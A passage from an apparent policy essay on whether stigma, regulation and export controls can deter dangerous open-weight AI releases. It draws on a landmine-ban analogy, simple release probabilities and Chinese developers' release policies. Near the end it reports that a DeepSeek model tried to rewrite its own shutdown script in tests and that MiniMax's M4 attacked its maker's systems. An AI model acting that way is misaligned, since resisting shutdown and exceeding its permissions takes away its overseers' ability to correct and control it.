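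Concern about dangerous releases already seems to have some influence on developers, though in Z.ai's case it delayed a release without preventing it. In August 2026 the company postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and cited safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese company had publicly justified a delay in that way. By October, Epoch AI was testing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model and ranked it first among such models for hacking.

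### Why one release can be enough

Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, each has a 30% chance of doing so in any year, and stigma cuts that chance to 6%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the developers decide independently and that their chances stay the same from year to year.

The expected number of releases in a year is the number of developers multiplied by the chance for each:

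10 × 0.30 = 3 without stigma, and 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 with it.

This is a fall of 80%. To find the chance of at least one release, we first calculate the chance that all ten developers hold back, and subtract it from 1:

1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 without stigma, and 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46 with it.

The chance of at least one dangerous release in a year therefore falls only by about half. The average wait for the first release rises from about three and a half months to about 19 months, a gain of a little over a year. Even with the stigma, the chance of at least one release over five years would be about 95%.

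With mines, the same 80% cut would do much more good. If the ten were armies, each with the same yearly chance of laying 100,000 mines, stigma would reduce the expected number of new mines from 300,000 to 60,000, and casualties would probably fall by a similar proportion. Each mine kills or injures only the few people near it, so whenever an army decides not to lay a minefield, fewer people are hurt, whatever the other nine do.

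A model's weights can be copied without limit. If nine developers hold back and a tenth publishes, attackers everywhere can use the published model, so the restraint of the other nine protects people much less. A dangerous model also stays dangerous, unlike American mines, whose batteries run down. AISI points out that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model or improve its safeguards.

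The result depends heavily on how many developers there are and whether any of them ignores the stigma.

| Situation | Expected releases in a year | Chance of at least one | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, no stigma | 3 | 97% | 1.0 |
| Ten developers, with stigma | 0.6 | 46% | 2.2 |
| The same, but one of the ten ignores it | 0.84 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Three developers, no stigma | 0.9 | 66% | 1.5 |
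| Three developers, with stigma | 0.18 | 17% | 5.9 |

Stigma delays release by over four years when only three developers can publish such a model, but by about one year when ten can. It is therefore most useful early, while few companies have the necessary skill and computing power. The number of capable developers will probably grow as methods spread and costs fall.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that developers decide independently. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a policy change in Beijing could affect many of them at once. In the extreme case, where one government decides for all ten developers, the yearly chance of any release would fall from 30% to 6%, and the average wait would rise from about three years to about 17. But the same dependence would make release more likely if that government encouraged publication.

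The calculation also ignores degrees of danger. A later model may be much more capable than the first dangerous one, so a norm that had failed once could still prevent greater harm. A release that led to a visible disaster might even strengthen the norm.

Extra time can help a lot if defenders use it. AISI says the lag between closed and open models lets people with access to the best closed systems find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. For hacking, that lag is now about 4–7 months. If stigma added a year, it would roughly triple. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, but many organisations never install the fixes, which is why the criminals Sanabria describes can still make money from old flaws.

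## What could make a dangerous release costly to an outside developer?

A developer that has joined no agreement still needs investors, staff, customers, somewhere to host its weights and a government that lets it publish. Since the summer of 2026, several Chinese developers have tested, delayed or restricted models before publishing them. But no major developer is widely known to have permanently given up a planned release because others objected.

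| Who | What they could withhold | Do copies elsewhere defeat it? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Downloads | Yes | Yes, for small models made for abuse |
| Cloud companies | Machines to run the model | Partly, for the largest models | Not for a leading model |
| Investors | Capital | No | No known case |
| Business customers | Payment for the developer's services | No | Only over data security |
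| Foreign regulators | Access to a market | Only for the weights, not for the developer's income | App bans, but no known ban on weights |
| Staff and other researchers | Labour and respect | No | Yes, against one small model |
| The developer's own government | Permission to publish | No, if it acts before release | Partly, in China since October 2026 |

Pressure that starts after a model is published cannot bring back the copies, but it can still hurt the developer, so a developer who expects it may decide not to release the model.

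### Hosts and cloud companies

Hugging Face has removed a model after protests. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, published GPT-4chan, which he had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. Hugging Face soon disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies stayed online elsewhere.

Developers can also release a model without a hosting site. In September 2023 the French company Mistral published its first model by posting a BitTorrent link, which lets users copy files from one another without a central site. Alibaba runs a large hosting site in China, so Chinese developers don't depend on Hugging Face, although they would lose foreign users if they left it.

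In May 2025, objections from payment companies forced Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models, because few people own machines that can run them. If the biggest cloud companies refused to run a dangerous model, small-time criminals would have to find a less careful provider or settle for a weaker model, but a hostile state would be barely affected. So far, cloud companies have competed to offer new open models. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025, even though Microsoft did not let its own staff use DeepSeek's app.

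### Investors, customers and colleagues

Funds that excluded makers of cluster munitions could work from a published list of producers, but nobody keeps a comparable list of dangerous AI releases. Outside investors could put some pressure on Z.ai and MiniMax, which have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. They would have less influence at DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control through a large funding round in November, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

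Business customers could cancel their contracts for a developer's own service, but companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines often pay the developer nothing.

Governments have boycotted a Chinese developer before, but because they worried about what it did with users' data, not because it released a dangerous model. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among those that blocked or banned DeepSeek's app on official devices, and NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it. A government that downloads the weights and runs them itself avoids the data problem, so these bans gave DeepSeek no reason to stop publishing weights.

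After Kilcher released GPT-4chan, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public condemnation that several hundred people signed. They objected mainly to Kilcher letting the model post on the message board without telling its users. Kilcher was one man with a small model, and it is hard to know whether public shaming would work on a company with thousands of employees and a government behind it.

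Employees can be more effective than outside critics. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Staff at an open-weight developer may be slower to protest against a release, since many probably joined because they believe in openness.

### Foreign regulators

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Open models are exempt from some of the act's paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

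Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would close the official download page but leave every existing copy in use.

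A developer with no staff or income in Europe could ignore such an order. The threat is more serious for a developer that wants European customers, because those customers must also obey the act. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that organisations under EU rules may have to test DeepSeek's weights independently before using them in high-risk work. This makes a poorly documented model more expensive to adopt, which puts its developer at a modest disadvantage.

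Foreign governments could also restrict what a developer needs to build a model, especially advanced chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. However, chip controls slow a careful developer as much as a reckless one, so they give neither a reason to behave better.

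### The developer's own government

A developer's own government can stop a release before it happens. China took a step towards this on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that China forbids or restricts. The announcement by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also required companies, with immediate effect, to register before exporting any of these technologies.

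China's draft export rules would forbid exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict exporting AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave misuse as a reason, saying that malicious groups that obtained such technology could threaten the security of China and the rest of the world, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* for the state news agency Xinhua.

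The same draft would make open release easy. A company that open-sources AI technology would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied, and technology that is already public would need no licence. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on "as usual".

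It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is very good at finding flaws would count as one of the listed technologies. If it did, officials could hold back a model like GLM-5.3 by refusing one licence. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke, 2026) described how the surprise proposal had worried foreign start-ups and research institutions that use Chinese models.

Chinese officials had been considering limits for months. In July they talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Official pressure may have contributed to Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 the following month, but there is no public evidence that anyone in government asked for the delay.

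The Chinese government imposed its controls to protect its own networks and keep valuable technology at home, not in response to stigma. But because its rules cover so many open-weight developers, a campaign could achieve more by persuading Chinese officials than by shaming the companies one by one.

### The rewards of openness

Both great powers also encourage companies to publish their models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi then called for governments to "ensure security and controllability". Chinese policy has paired development with security for years, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them for open-weight models.

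American policy favours open models more plainly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised "a supportive environment for open models" and said they have "geostrategic value" because businesses and universities around the world may adopt them as standards. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

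The rival American officials have in mind is China. Many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Developers elsewhere now build on Chinese models instead. Each government can therefore tell its companies that if they hold back, the other country's models will spread.

Publishing a model also benefits the company that made it. It made DeepSeek famous within days in January 2025, and it gives a smaller company users that it could not afford to serve on its own machines. A developer that holds back its best model loses publicity and users, and perhaps its government's approval.

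### What developers have held back

The most detailed promise so far came from DeepSeek on 3 December 2026. Under its new policy, the company will now decide separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer the model as an online service. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

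| Tier | Ability in any one area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same, and written evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

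DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. This is sensible because the filters run on DeepSeek's computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

DeepSeek will mostly be checking itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, legal, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). ChinaTechNews adds that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary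 promises when safety conflicts with profit.

The upper limit of the lowest tier, L1, is also relative, so a less careful rival can raise it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70 on a hacking test and a new DeepSeek model scores 75. The new model belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 80, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is as capable as before.

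DeepSeek's twelve-page policy came about a week after an unfavourable test. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the service's filters and in 12% with them. The policy probably took longer than a week to write, so the test is unlikely to be the whole explanation for it. DeepSeek has promised to explain in every future release why it thought publication was justified. Critics can hold it to that promise, so rhetorical entrapment is possible with DeepSeek for the first time.

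MiniMax launched its M4 model in the same week through its own service. It plans to publish the weights after its own staff and outside testers complete safety evaluations, which it hopes will happen within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). MiniMax reported that during testing M4 broke modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly reported breaking before, and attacked the company's own systems.

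The company restricted some of M4's abilities in the general release and reserved them for a few approved research institutions in China, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. Limiting access to domestic institutions suggests that the export rules, as well as safety, may have influenced the decision. Moonshot also weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing it in November.

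American developers had hesitated earlier. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version was below the company's threshold for high risk. It published the model in August. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, until then the best-known advocate of open release, wrote in July 2025 that his company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

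These decisions followed earlier promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers that included the company now called Z.ai promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared with Western ones. Neither set of commitments has an enforcement mechanism.

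The oldest example is GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 of computing. Rivals could have ended the nine-month delay sooner if they had wanted to.

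In most of these cases the developer delayed release or weakened the model, and then published it or still planned to. Fear of criticism probably influenced some decisions, but so did concern about real harm and about regulators. The companies' public statements do not show how much each motive mattered.

### Would a campaign serve the closed companies?

Supporters of open models suspect that warnings about these models help the companies that sell closed ones. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", meaning they wanted rules that would shut out competitors. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge against Anthropic.

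Closed developers do have a motive to support such a norm. Open-weight models are cheaper than theirs, so they could charge more if the best ones were kept off the market. The leading closed developers are also American, while most of the leading open ones are Chinese, so officials in Beijing could dismiss a campaign based in London or San Francisco as trade policy.

Campaigners could reply that much of the evidence of danger comes from organizations with nothing to sell, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax have now accepted part of the argument. They could also refuse money from AI companies and demand that closed models undergo the same tests before the public gets access, as Senator Leahy wanted the mine ban to hold every nation to one standard.

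Whatever the campaigners' motives, the critics are right that even an identical standard would favour closed developers, because they can still police how people use their models. A delay would reduce the unfairness. If developers held back a dangerous model for six months while software companies fixed the flaws it could find, closed developers' advantage would last six months instead of being permanent.

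### Could middle powers write a treaty?

No organisation comparable to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines campaigns against dangerous AI releases. In September 2023 about two dozen people protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of its models, and Meta released a stronger model the following April. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent scientists and politicians signed in September 2025, comes closer to a campaign. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and one of its examples was the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to attack critical infrastructure. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

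In late 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI proposed that middle powers form a coalition without the United States and China. It would deter any country from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, partly by restricting trade with non-members. The plan relies more on economic pressure than on stigma, and it is meant to stop countries from building such systems, not from publishing model weights. No government appears to have backed a proposal for a treaty on model weights that copies the mine ban.

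Most recent work on middle powers and AI has a different aim. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise that cooperation. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) describes four possible futures for these countries.

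Some doubt that middle powers are independent enough to act. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Canada could defy Washington over mines at little risk to its economy, but a country whose hospitals and banks run on American or Chinese AI has more to lose.

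Middle powers also have a reason to oppose such a treaty, since open weights make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. China adds to that incentive by promising easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it has promoted. A treaty would have a better chance if it covered only the few most dangerous models and gave members something in return, such as early access for the people who defend their networks.

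Governments may not try to deter dangerous releases until something goes wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be possible only in a crisis. The 2006 war in Lebanon gave the campaign against cluster munitions such an opportunity, but after a disaster caused by an open-weight model, attackers would still have the model.
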